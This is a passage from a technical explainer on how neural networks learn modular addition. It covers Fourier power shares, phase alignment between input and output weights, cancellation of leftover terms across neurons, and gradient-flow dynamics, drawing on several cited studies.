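The IPR is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, and 1/n if n coefficients are equally large and the rest are zero. Unlike the power share, it depends on the whole spectrum. For example, if the dominant frequency at p = 23 has a share of 0.6, the IPR computed from the power shares is 0.52 when a single other frequency holds the remaining 0.4, but 0.38 when the other ten frequencies divide it equally.

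However, He and colleagues compute the IPR from separate cosine and sine coefficients, and this makes it depend on phase. A pure wave with phase φ has a cosine coefficient proportional to cos φ and a sine coefficient proportional to −sin φ. The sum of their squares is proportional to cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, so

IPR = cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ = 1 − ½ sin²(2φ)

This equals 1 at phases of 0 and 90 degrees, where one of the two coefficients is zero, but only 0.5 at 45 degrees, where they are equal. Two neurons whose weights are both perfect cosines can therefore have IPRs that differ by a factor of two. Adding the squared cosine and sine coefficients at each frequency to get one power per frequency, and then summing the squared power shares, fixes this. The table compares the measures at p = 23.

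| Weights | Power share | IPR, separate coefficients | IPR, power per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wave, phase 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One wave, phase 45 degrees | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two equal waves, both with phase 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random weights, on average | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The second and third rows have the same IPR on separate coefficients, although one neuron has a single frequency and the other has two. He et al. average the IPR over all neurons, which removes most of this problem. The average is 0.75 if every neuron has a single frequency and the phases are spread evenly, so a final value of 0.75 does not mean that a quarter of the power lies at other frequencies. A rise from 0.12 towards 0.75 during training is good evidence that the spectra are becoming concentrated.

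### How concentrated trained neurons are

Trained networks exceed these baselines by a wide margin. In the main transformer of Yip and colleagues, most neurons have shares above 0.96 on the input side and 0.98 on the output side, while random weights at p = 59 would average 0.14. The probability that a share reaches 0.96 by chance is 29 · 0.04²⁸, or about 2 in 10³⁸, so correcting for the number of neurons makes no difference.

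Their result also holds beyond that one network. Across all 151 random seeds, one frequency explained over 90 percent of the variance of the input to most neurons.

Li and colleagues found even purer spectra in a harder version of the task, the sum of four numbers modulo 47. They trained a network with 2,944 neurons on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs. After training, the largest power share was almost 1 for every neuron, meaning that nearly all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. Their activation function raises its input to the fourth power, so the purer spectra may come from the activation rather than the task.

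### When a phase is only noise

The DFT returns an angle for every coefficient, whether or not the weights contain a wave. In the worked example with seven weights, the coefficients at frequencies 1 and 3 are zero, but a computer would get rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ and calculate a phase from each.

Suppose that a neuron's weights are a cosine with magnitude α plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The cosine alone would put c_k at a distance of pα/2 from the origin. The noise moves the point by about σ√(p/2) along each axis. Movement towards or away from the origin changes only the magnitude. Sideways movement changes the angle, and if it is small, the change in radians is the sideways movement divided by the distance:

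phase error ≈ σ√(p/2) / (pα/2) = (σ/α) · √(2/p)

The phase error is therefore the size of the noise divided by the size of the coefficient. When the coefficient is no larger than the noise, the point can land on any side of the origin, so the phase is almost meaningless.

An analyst can estimate the noise from the other frequencies. If the dominant frequency has power share s and the rest is noise spread evenly over the other m − 1 frequencies, then

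phase error ≈ √((1 − s) / (2(m − 1)s))

At p = 23, the error in φ is 2.6 degrees for a share of 0.96 and 13 degrees for a share of 0.5. The error in φ is doubled in the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ. If the input and output weights are equally noisy, the error in D is √5 times the error in φ, or about 6 and 29 degrees.

These estimates assume that the wave is real. For a list of pure noise with a typical largest share of 0.27, the second formula would give a phase error of 21 degrees, although the phase is random. One should therefore test the peak before estimating the phase error.

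Yip and colleagues found that the output phase at each neuron's dominant frequency was almost exactly twice the input phase. This relationship did not hold in general when they read the same frequency in neurons where it was not dominant. The input phases at each neuron's fourth-strongest frequency also had no visible relationship to those at its dominant frequency.

A reasonable rule is to keep a neuron for phase analysis only if its input and output weights both exceed the Bonferroni threshold and have the same dominant frequency. At the thresholds for 512 lists in the table above, the estimated phase error is between 9 and 11 degrees for every p listed, so the neurons that pass have usable phases. Requiring the frequencies to match is a useful extra check because, with random weights at p = 23, they match in only 1 neuron in 11.

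The rule removes neurons whose spectra are still flat after training. If they stayed in, their random phases would make the phases in a frequency group look more evenly spread than they are. But exclusions can also make a network look tidier than it is, so a paper should give the thresholds, the number of neurons that failed each condition, and the fraction of the network's total squared weight that they hold. The last figure is needed because the power share is a ratio and doesn't show how large a neuron's weights are. Excluded neurons hardly affect the network's answers if their weights are tiny, but if their weights are large, they could be doing something that the Fourier reading misses.

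## Why does the output phase equal the sum of the input phases?

The phases add for the same reason that x and y do. A suitable activation function in effect multiplies a cosine of x by a cosine of y, and the product contains a cosine whose angle is the sum of the two angles. That sum includes x + y, which the network needs, and both input phases. The output weights match this cosine only if their phase equals the sum of the input phases.

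For a neuron with separate input weights, whose phases are φ_1 and φ_2, this means

ψ = φ_1 + φ_2

With tied input weights there is only one input phase, so ψ = 2φ. Both equations hold up to multiples of 360 degrees, since 350 degrees and −10 degrees are the same phase. The misalignment D = φ_1 + φ_2 − ψ, or 2φ − ψ for tied weights, measures how far a neuron departs from the relation.

If a neuron with tied weights is aligned, four numbers describe it instead of five, because ψ = 2φ. However, ψ doesn't determine φ. An output phase of 40 degrees could come from an input phase of 20 or 200 degrees, since both double to 40 modulo 360. With separate weights, the input phases could be any pair that sums to the output phase.

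### The derivation with the quadratic activation

Take a neuron with the quadratic activation and separate input weights of equal magnitude α. Write w for w_k, a for the angle wx + φ_1 and b for the angle wy + φ_2. The neuron's output is then

α²(cos a + cos b)² = α²[1 + ½ cos 2a + ½ cos 2b + cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)]

The first three terms come from squaring each cosine, and the last two come from the cross term, 2 cos a cos b. Only cos(a + b) varies with the sum of the inputs alone, and it equals cos(w(x + y) + φ_1 + φ_2).

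To find what the neuron adds to the logit of answer j, we multiply its output by the output weight β cos(wj + ψ). The wave in x + y then becomes

½α²β [cos(w(x + y − j) + D) + cos(w(x + y + j) + φ_1 + φ_2 + ψ)]

The first cosine is the signal. If D = 0, it reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer for every pair of inputs and every choice of input phases. A misalignment of 90 degrees shifts this maximum by a quarter of a cycle, so the cosine is zero at the correct answer.

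All the other terms also affect the correct answer's logit, but for odd p their effects cancel exactly when we average over all p² pairs of inputs. This leaves

average contribution to the correct answer's logit = ½α²β cos D

The output weights have a mean of zero, so for any input pair the neuron's contributions to the p answers add up to zero. The formula therefore also gives the correct answer's average lead over the mean logit. This lead is largest at D = 0, half as large at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees it is negative, and at 180 degrees the neuron lowers the correct logit by as much as an aligned neuron raises it. A misalignment of 10 degrees reduces the lead by only 1.5 percent. He and colleagues show that while the weights are small, lowering the loss is nearly the same as raising this average lead. Training therefore favours aligned neurons.

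If the two input magnitudes differ, their product replaces α². For tied weights, He and colleagues write the size of a neuron's contribution as αβ², but the derivation gives α²β because the activation squares the input weights but not the output weights.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* expresses the relation compactly in complex numbers. At the neuron's frequency, the Fourier coefficient of the output weights is a positive multiple of the product of the two input coefficients. Multiplying complex numbers adds their angles, so this is equivalent to ψ = φ_1 + φ_2.

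### The leftover terms

Multiplying all five terms of the neuron's output by the output weight gives nine waves: the signal and eight leftovers. Gromov worked out this expansion for arbitrary phases. The table shows the phase that remains in each wave once the neuron is aligned.

| Angle, without its phase | Size (signal = 1) | Phase, separate weights | Phase, tied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| w(x + y − j), the signal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
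| wj | 2 | φ_1 + φ_2 | 2φ |
| w(x + y + j) | 1 | 2φ_1 + 2φ_2 | 4φ |
| w(x − y + j) | 1 | 2φ_1 | 2φ |
| w(x − y − j) | 1 | −2φ_2 | −2φ |
| w(2x − j) | ½ | φ_1 − φ_2 | 0 |
| w(2y − j) | ½ | φ_2 − φ_1 | 0 |
| w(2x + j) | ½ | 3φ_1 + φ_2 | 4φ |
| w(2y + j) | ½ | φ_1 + 3φ_2 | 4φ |

The largest leftover, in the second row, is twice the size of the signal. It comes from the constant 1 in the neuron's output, so it does not depend on the inputs and favours the same answers for every pair.

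These terms explain why a single neuron can score a wrong answer above the correct one even when it is perfectly aligned. For the inputs 17 and 9, the neuron with p = 23, k = 1, both magnitudes 1 and both phases 0 scored the answer 0 above the correct answer, 3. Its signal alone gives 0.50 for answer 3 and 0.34 for answer 0, which is the correct order. The leftovers add −0.01 to answer 3 and 0.37 to answer 0, which puts the wrong answer ahead.

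With separate weights, every leftover has a phase that varies from neuron to neuron, so the leftovers can cancel across many neurons while the signals add up. With tied weights, the waves in 2x − j and 2y − j have no phase, so they do not cancel this way.

### Why ReLU doubles the phase

ReLU does not square its input, so the step that produced cos(a + b) is not available. With tied weights, however, we can first rewrite the neuron's input as a product:

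α cos(wx + φ) + α cos(wy + φ) = 2α cos(w(x − y)/2) · cos(w(x + y)/2 + φ)

If we write A for the first factor, including the 2α, and u for the angle in the second factor, the neuron receives A cos u. The angle u contains half the sum of the inputs and one φ. An output wave of frequency k needs the whole sum, so the activation function has to double u.

ReLU does this through its absolute-value part. We can split it into two halves:

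ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2

The linear half passes on ½A cos u, which is just half of the neuron's input, a wave in x plus a wave in y. It contains no wave in x + y. The other half is ½|A| · |cos u|. Taking the absolute value folds the troughs of the cosine upwards, so |cos u| has two crests in each turn of u, where cos u has one. Its Fourier series is

|cos u| = 2/π + (4/π) [cos 2u / 3 − cos 4u / 15 + cos 6u / 35 − ...]

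After the constant, the leading term is cos 2u, where 2u = w(x + y) + 2φ. Doubling u gives the full sum x + y and also doubles the phase, so the matching output phase is 2φ. The next term, cos 4u, is only a fifth as large. It has frequency 2k, so it contributes no signal through output weights that are a pure cosine of frequency k.

Multiplying the cos 2u term by the output weight gives the signal of a ReLU neuron:

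(2αβ/3π) · |cos(w(x − y)/2)| · cos(w(x + y − j) + D)

The neuron's contribution at the correct answer is again proportional to cos D, but its strength also depends on the difference between the inputs. If x and y are about half a cycle apart, their waves nearly cancel before they reach the activation function, and the neuron contributes almost nothing. If the two inputs have separate weights of equal magnitude, the same steps work with u = (w(x + y) + φ_1 + φ_2)/2. Doubling u gives w(x + y) + φ_1 + φ_2, so the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

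Yip and colleagues split ReLU in the same way. One of their appendices swaps the integrals for the two halves, which would put the signal in the linear half, but the surrounding text agrees with the derivation.

The same argument implies that a neuron with tied weights needs an activation function with an even part. An even function, which gives the same value for z and −z, turns cos u into a sum of cosines of even multiples of u. An odd function, which changes sign with z, gives only odd multiples. For example, cos³u = ¾ cos u + ¼ cos 3u, which has no cos 2u term.

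He and colleagues replaced the activation function of their trained ReLU network with several other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the quadratic, the absolute value, the fourth power, the eighth power and the exponential function, which is neither even nor odd but has a large even part. Accuracy fell to 3.6 percent with the cube.

This experiment shows what existing weights can do, but it doesn't test whether a network can learn them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained networks with separate weights from scratch and saw a similar pattern. With suitable weight decay, the quadratic and ReLU networks generalized well. The tanh network did badly on unseen pairs, and the linear network could hardly fit its training data. Wang and colleagues explain this with a Taylor expansion around zero, whose squared term they say drives the learning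 of modular addition. Tanh, an S-shaped odd function, has no squared term.

### What trained networks show

In Gromov's networks, the distribution of D over the neurons peaked strongly at zero. The peak was sharper after training with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, than after plain gradient descent. Four later studies checked the relation in quite different networks.

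| Study | p | Hidden neurons | Input weights | Training data | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yip and colleagues | 59 | 512, ReLU, in a transformer with constant attention | Tied | 80 percent of pairs | R² above 0.99 between the phases at frequency 12 |
| He and colleagues | 23 | 512, ReLU | Tied | All pairs | Points lie on the line ψ = 2φ |
| *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* | 15 | 1,024, quadratic | Separate | All pairs | Points lie close to the line ψ = φ_1 + φ_2 |
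| Wang and colleagues | 113 | 2,000, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | Separate | 80 percent of pairs, a tenth of them with random labels | Phases align as the frequencies come to match |

The relation does not seem to depend on one particular set-up, since it appears with three activation functions, with a modulus that is not prime, and even when some of the training answers are wrong. However, most of this evidence consists of scatter plots. The experiment with p = 15 also held every weight vector at a fixed length while the phases developed, which ordinary training does not do. In the networks of Wang and colleagues, weight decay shrank most neurons towards zero, so the relation describes the minority that grew.

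The results are less consistent in the largest replication, by Yip and colleagues. They compared the phases only in the 100 of their 151 transformers whose input and output frequencies matched in every neuron. In 78 of these, R² was above 0.9 at all key frequencies.

The other 22 networks may still have been aligned at most of their key frequencies, because a network missed the target if R² was too low at just one. The 100 networks had 358 key frequencies between them, or three to four each. But an R² of 0.9 still allows sizable errors. R² is the share of the variance in the output phases that a straight line accounts for. Phases spread evenly around the circle have a standard deviation of about 104 degrees, so an R² of 0.9 leaves typical errors of about 33 degrees. Neurons with errors of that size would supply about 85 percent of the signal that perfectly aligned neurons would. At an R²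 of 0.99, the typical error is about 10 degrees and the loss of signal is under 2 percent.

### Measuring alignment on a circle

A more basic problem with R² is that ordinary regression treats angles as positions on a line. Suppose a neuron has 2φ = 179 degrees and ψ = −179 degrees. The two directions are only 2 degrees apart, but a regression treats the difference as 358 degrees, and the neuron appears in the opposite corner of the scatter plot.

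A few such points can lower R² substantially. If 100 perfectly aligned neurons have phases spread evenly between −180 and 180 degrees, a tiny error that pushes one neuron's output phase across the boundary lowers R² from 1 to 0.88. That is below the threshold of 0.9, so wrap-around could account for some of the 22 networks that missed it.

Adding or subtracting whole turns until each ψ is as close as possible to 2φ makes R² too high instead. As φ runs once around the circle, 2φ covers two full turns, so moving each ψ next to its 2φ forces the points into a band along the diagonal. R² is then about 0.8 even if the input and output phases are completely unrelated.

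Statistics for directions avoid both problems. For a frequency group of M neurons, compute the misalignment D of each neuron, place it on a circle of radius 1 as the complex number exp(iD), and average the M points. The distance of this average from the centre is the mean resultant length:

L = |(1/M) Σ_m exp(iD_m)|

L is 1 if all the neurons have the same misalignment, and 0 if their misalignments are spread evenly around the circle, because the points then cancel. Adding a whole turn to any phase doesn't change L or the direction of the averaged point. For three neurons with computed misalignments of 358, 2 and −1 degrees, the ordinary mean is about 120 degrees, which is far from all three. The averaged point lies at about −0.3 degrees, with L above 0.999.

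As with power shares, the result needs to be compared with chance. For M neurons with random phases, L averages about 0.89/√M and exceeds √(3/M) about 5 percent of the time. A network with 512 neurons and p = 23 has about 47 neurons in each frequency group, so random phases would give an average L of 0.13 and a 5 percent threshold of 0.25.

A high L shows that the neurons' values of D are close to one another, but not that they are close to zero. If an analyst numbers the residues from 1 instead of 0 without correcting for it, every D in a frequency group shifts by the same angle and L stays the same. The angle of the averaged point reveals the shift, so it belongs in the report alongside L.

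The average of cos D combines both checks, because it equals L times the cosine of that angle. If the neurons in a group have equal magnitudes, the average is also the fraction of its largest possible signal that the group supplies. If the magnitudes differ, the analyst should weight each neuron by α²β for the quadratic activation with tied weights, or by αβ for ReLU.

He and colleagues instead track alignment during training with the average of |sin D|. This average falls to zero when the neurons align, but |sin D| is also zero for a neuron with D = 180 degrees, which lowers the correct answer's logit as much as possible. The average of cos D distinguishes the two cases because cos D is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

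## What do the frequencies and phases of all the neurons show together?

Together, the frequencies and phases show how a network gets right answers from individually unreliable neurons. Even an aligned neuron adds leftover waves to the logits that can give a wrong answer the highest logit. Most of these waves shift with the neuron's input phase, so they cancel when the neurons at a frequency have phases all around the circle, while the waves that peak at the correct answer add up. He et al. compare this to a majority vote in which every vote has a different bias.

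### Three neurons that correct one another

In the earlier example with p = 23 and a quadratic activation, a neuron with frequency 1, phase 0 and magnitudes of 1 received the inputs 17 and 9. It added more to the answer 0 than to the correct answer, 3. Suppose we add two neurons with the same frequency and magnitudes but with input phases of 60 and 120 degrees. If the new neurons are aligned, their output phases are 120 and 240 degrees.

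| Input phase | Neuron's output | Added to answer 3 | Added to answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 60 degrees | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 120 degrees | 0.55 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| Total, before rounding | | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The third neuron raises answer 3 and lowers answer 0, which puts the correct answer ahead. In fact, these three neurons get all 529 sums right. Doubling their input phases gives 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and doubling again gives the same three angles in a different order. Both sets are evenly spaced around the circle, so the leftovers with phases 2φ and 4φ cancel exactly. The total for answer j is then

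3 cos²(w(x − y)/2) · cos(w(x + y − j))

The second factor is largest at the correct answer. The first never reaches zero when p is odd, so the correct answer always wins.

But the correct answer wins by very little, because neighbouring answers get nearly the same score at frequency 1. Answers 2 and 4 are only 0.02 behind answer 3, and if x and y are about half a cycle apart, the lead shrinks to 0.0005. After the softmax, a network with only this frequency would give all 23 answers similar probabilities. More neurons or larger weights would increase the lead, but adding other frequencies is much more efficient, because their waves all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

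### The closed form with every frequency

He and colleagues call a network fully diversified if it meets three conditions:

1. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 has the same number of neurons, N.
2. The product α²β, which sets the size of a neuron's contribution, has the same value a for all neurons.
3. Within each frequency group, Σ exp(2iφ) = 0 and Σ exp(4iφ) = 0.

We can picture the third condition by drawing an arrow of length 1 at the angle 2φ for each neuron and laying the arrows end to end. The sum is zero if they lead back to the starting point. The paper prints this condition as the exponential of a sum, which can never be zero, but the online explainer by He and colleagues gives it correctly.

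With tied weights, every leftover wave has a phase of 2φ, −2φ, 4φ or zero. The third condition cancels all of them except the two with phase zero, so frequency group k adds

aN [½ cos(w_k(x + y − j)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2x − j)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2y − j))]

to the logit of answer j. The next step is to add up the groups. For a whole number z, the sum of cos(w_k z) over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies is (p − 1)/2 if z is a multiple of p, because every cosine is then 1. For any other z the sum is −½. Each of the three waves therefore becomes a single spike on a flat background:

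logit of j = (aN/2) · [−1 + (p/2)·1(j = x + y) + (p/4)·1(j = 2x) + (p/4)·1(j = 2y)]

Here 1(...) equals 1 if the equation in brackets holds modulo p, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if each of the 11 frequencies at p = 23 has three neurons like those in the table, the network has 33 neurons. For the inputs 17 and 9, the correct answer gets a logit of 15.75. The answers 11 and 18, which are 2·17 and 2·9 modulo 23, get 7.13, and the other 20 answers get −1.5. After the softmax, the correct answer has a probability of 99.96 percent.

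The false peaks at 2x and 2y rise half as far above the background as the true peak. The true peak is higher than they are by aNp/8, so larger weights make the prediction more confident without changing the predicted answer. When x = y, the three peaks coincide, so there is no false peak.

No choice of input phases can remove the false peaks from a network with tied weights, because the peaks come from the factor cos²(w_k(x − y)/2), which is the same for every neuron in a frequency group. With ReLU, the factor is |cos(w_k(x − y)/2)| instead. If the phases are uniform, its Fourier series gives false peaks a third as high as the true one.

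If the two inputs have separate weights and their phases vary independently, the false peaks disappear. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* also gives the formula that includes false peaks for separate weights, but derives it for tied weights.

### Removing frequencies and narrowing the phases

To test how much diversification matters, He and colleagues built networks directly from the cosine formulas, without training. They describe each network as having 128 neurons of equal strength. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight, and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. The first four figures are averages over every possible choice of that many frequencies. For comparison, a network that gives all 23 answers the same probability has a loss of 3.14.

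These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the networks with fewer frequencies also seem to have had fewer neurons. For one frequency with evenly spread phases, the formula gives a loss of 1.64 with about 12 neurons (128/11) and 0.55 with all 128. Even 0.55 is far larger than 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so spreading a fixed number of neurons over all the frequencies is clearly better than concentrating them on one.

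In a second set of networks, He and colleagues kept all the frequencies but spread the phases over only part of the circle. The middle column of the table gives the length of the arrow sum divided by the number of neurons, for phases spread evenly over each range. It is 0 when the leftover terms with phase 2φ cancel completely and 1 when they do not cancel at all.

| Range of input phases | Size of the average of exp(2iφ) | Loss |
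|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4π | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 0 to 0.8π | 0.23 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0 to 1.2π | 0.16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 to 1.6π | 0.19 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 to 2π | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With the narrowest range, the network does worse than one that gives every answer the same probability. A range of 1.2π works better than one of 1.6π, which doesn't quite fit He and colleagues' conclusion that phases need to span the full circle. Performance depends on how well the doubled phases balance (middle column), and they balance slightly better over 1.2π. By the same reasoning, a range of exactly π should work as well as the full circle for a quadratic network, because doubling the phases spreads them over the full circle.

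### Why the odd part of the activation function cancels

A ReLU network needs more than this, because half of ReLU is linear and a range of π does not cancel the linear half. The full circle does. Consider two neurons at the same frequency whose input phases differ by 180 degrees. Their input weights are exact opposites, so if one receives the number z, the other receives −z. Their output phases are the same, because doubling 180 degrees gives a full turn. Together the two neurons therefore multiply a single list of output weights by

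σ(z) + σ(−z)

If two neurons receive inputs z and −z, their outputs sum to zero for any odd activation function. With ReLU, they sum to |z|, because one neuron outputs |z| and the other outputs zero. The neurons in a real frequency group don't form perfect pairs, but the odd parts still cancel on average if the phases cover the circle uniformly.

This explains why He and colleagues' trained ReLU network stayed perfectly accurate when they replaced ReLU with |s| or s², but did no better than chance with s or s³. The losses support the explanation. Replacing ReLU with |s| doubles the even part, so it should double the correct answer's lead and roughly square a small loss. The loss was 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ with ReLU, and with |s| it was too small to show in the published table.

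The loss was 4.25 with s and 3.89 with s³. If the odd parts had cancelled perfectly, all the logits would have been equal and the loss would have been 3.14. Both losses were higher, so the remaining imbalance in the phases must have produced confident wrong answers.

### Neurons as sample points of an integral

Yip and colleagues describe the same cancellation in a different way. In their transformers, all neurons in a frequency group share the factor |cos(w(x − y)/2)|. Apart from that factor and its own magnitudes, a neuron's contribution to answer j depends only on its input phase. If a group had infinitely many neurons with phases spread uniformly around the circle, their sum would become an integral over φ:

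∫ ReLU(cos(w(x + y)/2 + φ)) · cos(wj + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(x + y − j)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the signal, with no other terms, because the linear half of ReLU integrates to zero and only the cos 2u term of the absolute-value half remains.

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it can only approximate the integral, much as rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, placed on the horizontal axis at the neuron's input phase. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve there, and its width depends on the neuron's magnitudes. Adding the areas gives the group's contribution to the logit. The approximation is good if the rectangles are wide where the gaps between phases are large and narrow where the gaps are small.

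For the main network, with p = 59, Yip and colleagues compared the sum with the exact integral for all inputs and calculated an upper bound on the error. The table gives the error and the bound as fractions of the integral's average size, both for the absolute-value part of ReLU.

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
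| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bound is useful because one can compute it from the weights without trying every input. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the curve stays close to the height of a neuron's rectangle near that neuron's phase. The calculation adds up the largest possible error for each rectangle and an allowance for neurons that are not perfectly aligned. Any bound below 1, including 0.70, guarantees that the error is smaller than the integral itself for every input.

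The bounds calculated from the weights are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. They are calculated as if every rectangle's error were as large as possible and in the same direction, but most of the errors in the network cancel. Yip and colleagues write that they do not know how to compute this cancellation efficiently.

The description also fits other networks. In the 100 transformers with matching input and output frequencies, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 295 of the 358 frequency groups. The median bound for those 295 groups was 0.40.

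### Are the phases evenly spaced or random?

Both descriptions rely on the phases being uniform. This can mean that they are evenly spaced around the circle, like the hour marks on a clock, or that each is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Independently drawn phases are equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, but they form clusters and leave gaps by chance.

The gaps between neighbouring phases can show whether the phases are evenly spaced or random. The standard deviation of the gaps is zero if the phases are evenly spaced, and almost the same as the mean gap if they are random, because many gaps are then tiny and a few are large. For frequency 12, Yip and colleagues found a mean gap of 0.054 radians and a standard deviation of 0.049, and concluded that the angles were roughly uniform.

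A mean gap of 0.054 implies about 116 neurons. If their phases were random, the ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean would be about 0.99, give or take 0.09. The observed ratio is 0.91, so the phases look randomly drawn and far from evenly spaced.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 100 transformers, counting a network as roughly uniform if the mean gap between its phases exceeded the standard deviation of the gaps. Of the 100 networks, 54 passed. This is a weak test, since a single group of random phases would pass it about half the time. The 54 networks would be better evidence of regular spacing if each had to pass at all of its key frequencies, which random phases would rarely do.

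*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, for a quadratic network with tied weights and random starting weights, the neurons' frequencies and phases become independent and uniformly distributed as the number of neurons grows. The uniformity comes from the random starting weights, so it doesn't require the neurons to interact. The proof uses an approximation for small logits, in which neurons don't affect each other's training.

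Random phases are enough for a wide network to answer reliably. The signal in a group of N neurons grows in proportion to N, while the noise from random phases grows only as √N. In a quadratic network with 512 neurons and p = 23, the correct answer's lead over a false peak is about seven times the typical size of the noise in that lead, so a mistake is very unlikely.

However, the small integration errors suggest that the neurons in trained networks balance better as a group than random draws would, even though the gaps look random. If 116 neurons had random phases and equal magnitudes, the typical error would be about 0.26 of the integral's average size. The actual error at frequency 12 was 0.05, about five times smaller.

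These findings are compatible, because each gap depends only on two neighbouring neurons. A slight surplus of phases on one side of the circle can produce a sizable leftover while the gaps still look random. Training can reduce that leftover by moving many phases slightly or by weakening neurons on the crowded side. Late in training, the neurons' contributions are large enough for the leftovers to affect the loss, so reducing the leftovers would lower the loss. This explanation is plausible, but the published gaps and errors don't show which of the two adjustments happened.

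One can test the balance directly by computing the averages of exp(iφ), exp(2iφ), exp(3iφ) and exp(4iφ) in each frequency group. The second and fourth matter for any activation function with an even part, and the first and third matter for cancelling the linear half of ReLU. He et al. checked one group in their main network and found that all the averages were close to zero. Random phases would typically give values of about 0.13 in one of that network's groups, as they do for the misalignment. Much smaller values indicate that the balance is not due to chance.

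As with the average of cos D, the analyst should weight the neurons if their magnitudes vary. In the network of He and colleagues, each of the two magnitudes varied little from neuron to neuron, so weighting would make little difference.

### Why some networks use only a few frequencies

The network of He and colleagues used all 11 available frequencies, but most of the 151 transformers of Yip and colleagues used only 3 to 5 of 29. The choice of frequencies seems arbitrary, since the key frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values across the 151 networks.

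How numbers enter the network appears to affect how many frequencies it learns. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks with moduli from 59 to 66. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned every frequency. Adding either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers reduced the number to a handful. Transformers have trainable embeddings, which explains why earlier studies of transformers found few frequencies.

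A handful is enough to get the right answers. McCracken and colleagues modelled the logits as a sum of m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies, all peaking at the correct answer. They proved that the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For p = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. The correct answer then has a logit of 5, and there is at least a 90 percent chance that no other answer comes within 0.5 of it. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of p, seven frequencies are enough for a modulus ten times as large. In experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

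The model leaves out the factor that depends on x − y. When this factor is close to zero at one frequency, a network with four frequencies has only three left to use, though smaller peaks in the neurons' spectra partly compensate. When all the frequencies are present, the factor matters less because only some groups are weak for any given pair of inputs.

Edelman, Morwani and colleagues proved that using every frequency gives the largest possible lead for the size of the weights in quadratic networks with one-hot inputs. McCracken and colleagues write that they do not know why a trainable embedding leads to a different solution. One possible reason is that all the neurons share the embedding. With one-hot inputs, each neuron has its own weight for every number, so its frequency can develop independently. With a shared embedding, when training strengthens a frequency that is useful to some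 neurons, that frequency also becomes stronger in the input to all the others. A few frequencies with an early advantage could then take over the whole network.

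## How do single frequencies and aligned phases arise during training?

Each neuron starts with a little of every frequency, and training amplifies one of them far more than the rest. He et al. applied the DFT throughout training to measure the input magnitude α, output magnitude β and misalignment D of every frequency in every neuron. While the weights are small, each frequency grows independently of the others. It grows faster as its phases align, and its phases align faster as it grows. The frequency with the best combination of large starting magnitudes and small starting misalignment soon becomes much larger than the others.

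### Why the frequencies do not interact

While the weights are small, the softmax gives every answer a probability close to 1/p, and training mainly raises the correct answer's average lead over the mean logit. A quadratic neuron with tied weights and a single frequency adds ½α²β cos D to this lead. If the neuron has many frequencies, their contributions simply add up:

average lead from one neuron = ½ Σ_k α_k² β_k cos D_k

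Squaring a sum of waves also produces products of different frequencies, such as cos(w_k x)·cos(w_l y), but their effect on the correct answer averages to zero. To find this effect, we multiply each product by an output wave in x + y with some frequency r. The average over all x is zero unless k = r, and the average over all y is zero unless l = r, so only terms with the same frequency in both input waves and the output wave contribute. The mean of the weights drops out in the same way. Different neurons don't interact at this stage either, because the network's lead is the sum of its neurons' leads.

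He and colleagues analyse gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a loss summed over all p² pairs. The sum multiplies the average lead by p². A change in α moves the whole weight vector √(p/2) times as far, which divides the rate of change by p/2. For each frequency, this gives

dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

Both magnitudes grow when the misalignment is below 90 degrees and shrink when it is above 90 degrees.

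### Why the phases align

The same calculation gives the speed at which the two phases rotate:

dφ/dt = −2p · β · sin D

dψ/dt = p · (α²/β) · sin D

If D = 2φ − ψ is between 0 and 180 degrees, φ falls and ψ rises, so 2φ and ψ move towards each other. Subtracting the second rate from twice the first gives

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the bracket in their main text, but the proof in their appendix has a plus sign. The bracket is always positive, so D moves towards zero from either side. D would also stay at exactly 180 degrees, but any deviation from there grows, and random starting phases almost never put D at that point.

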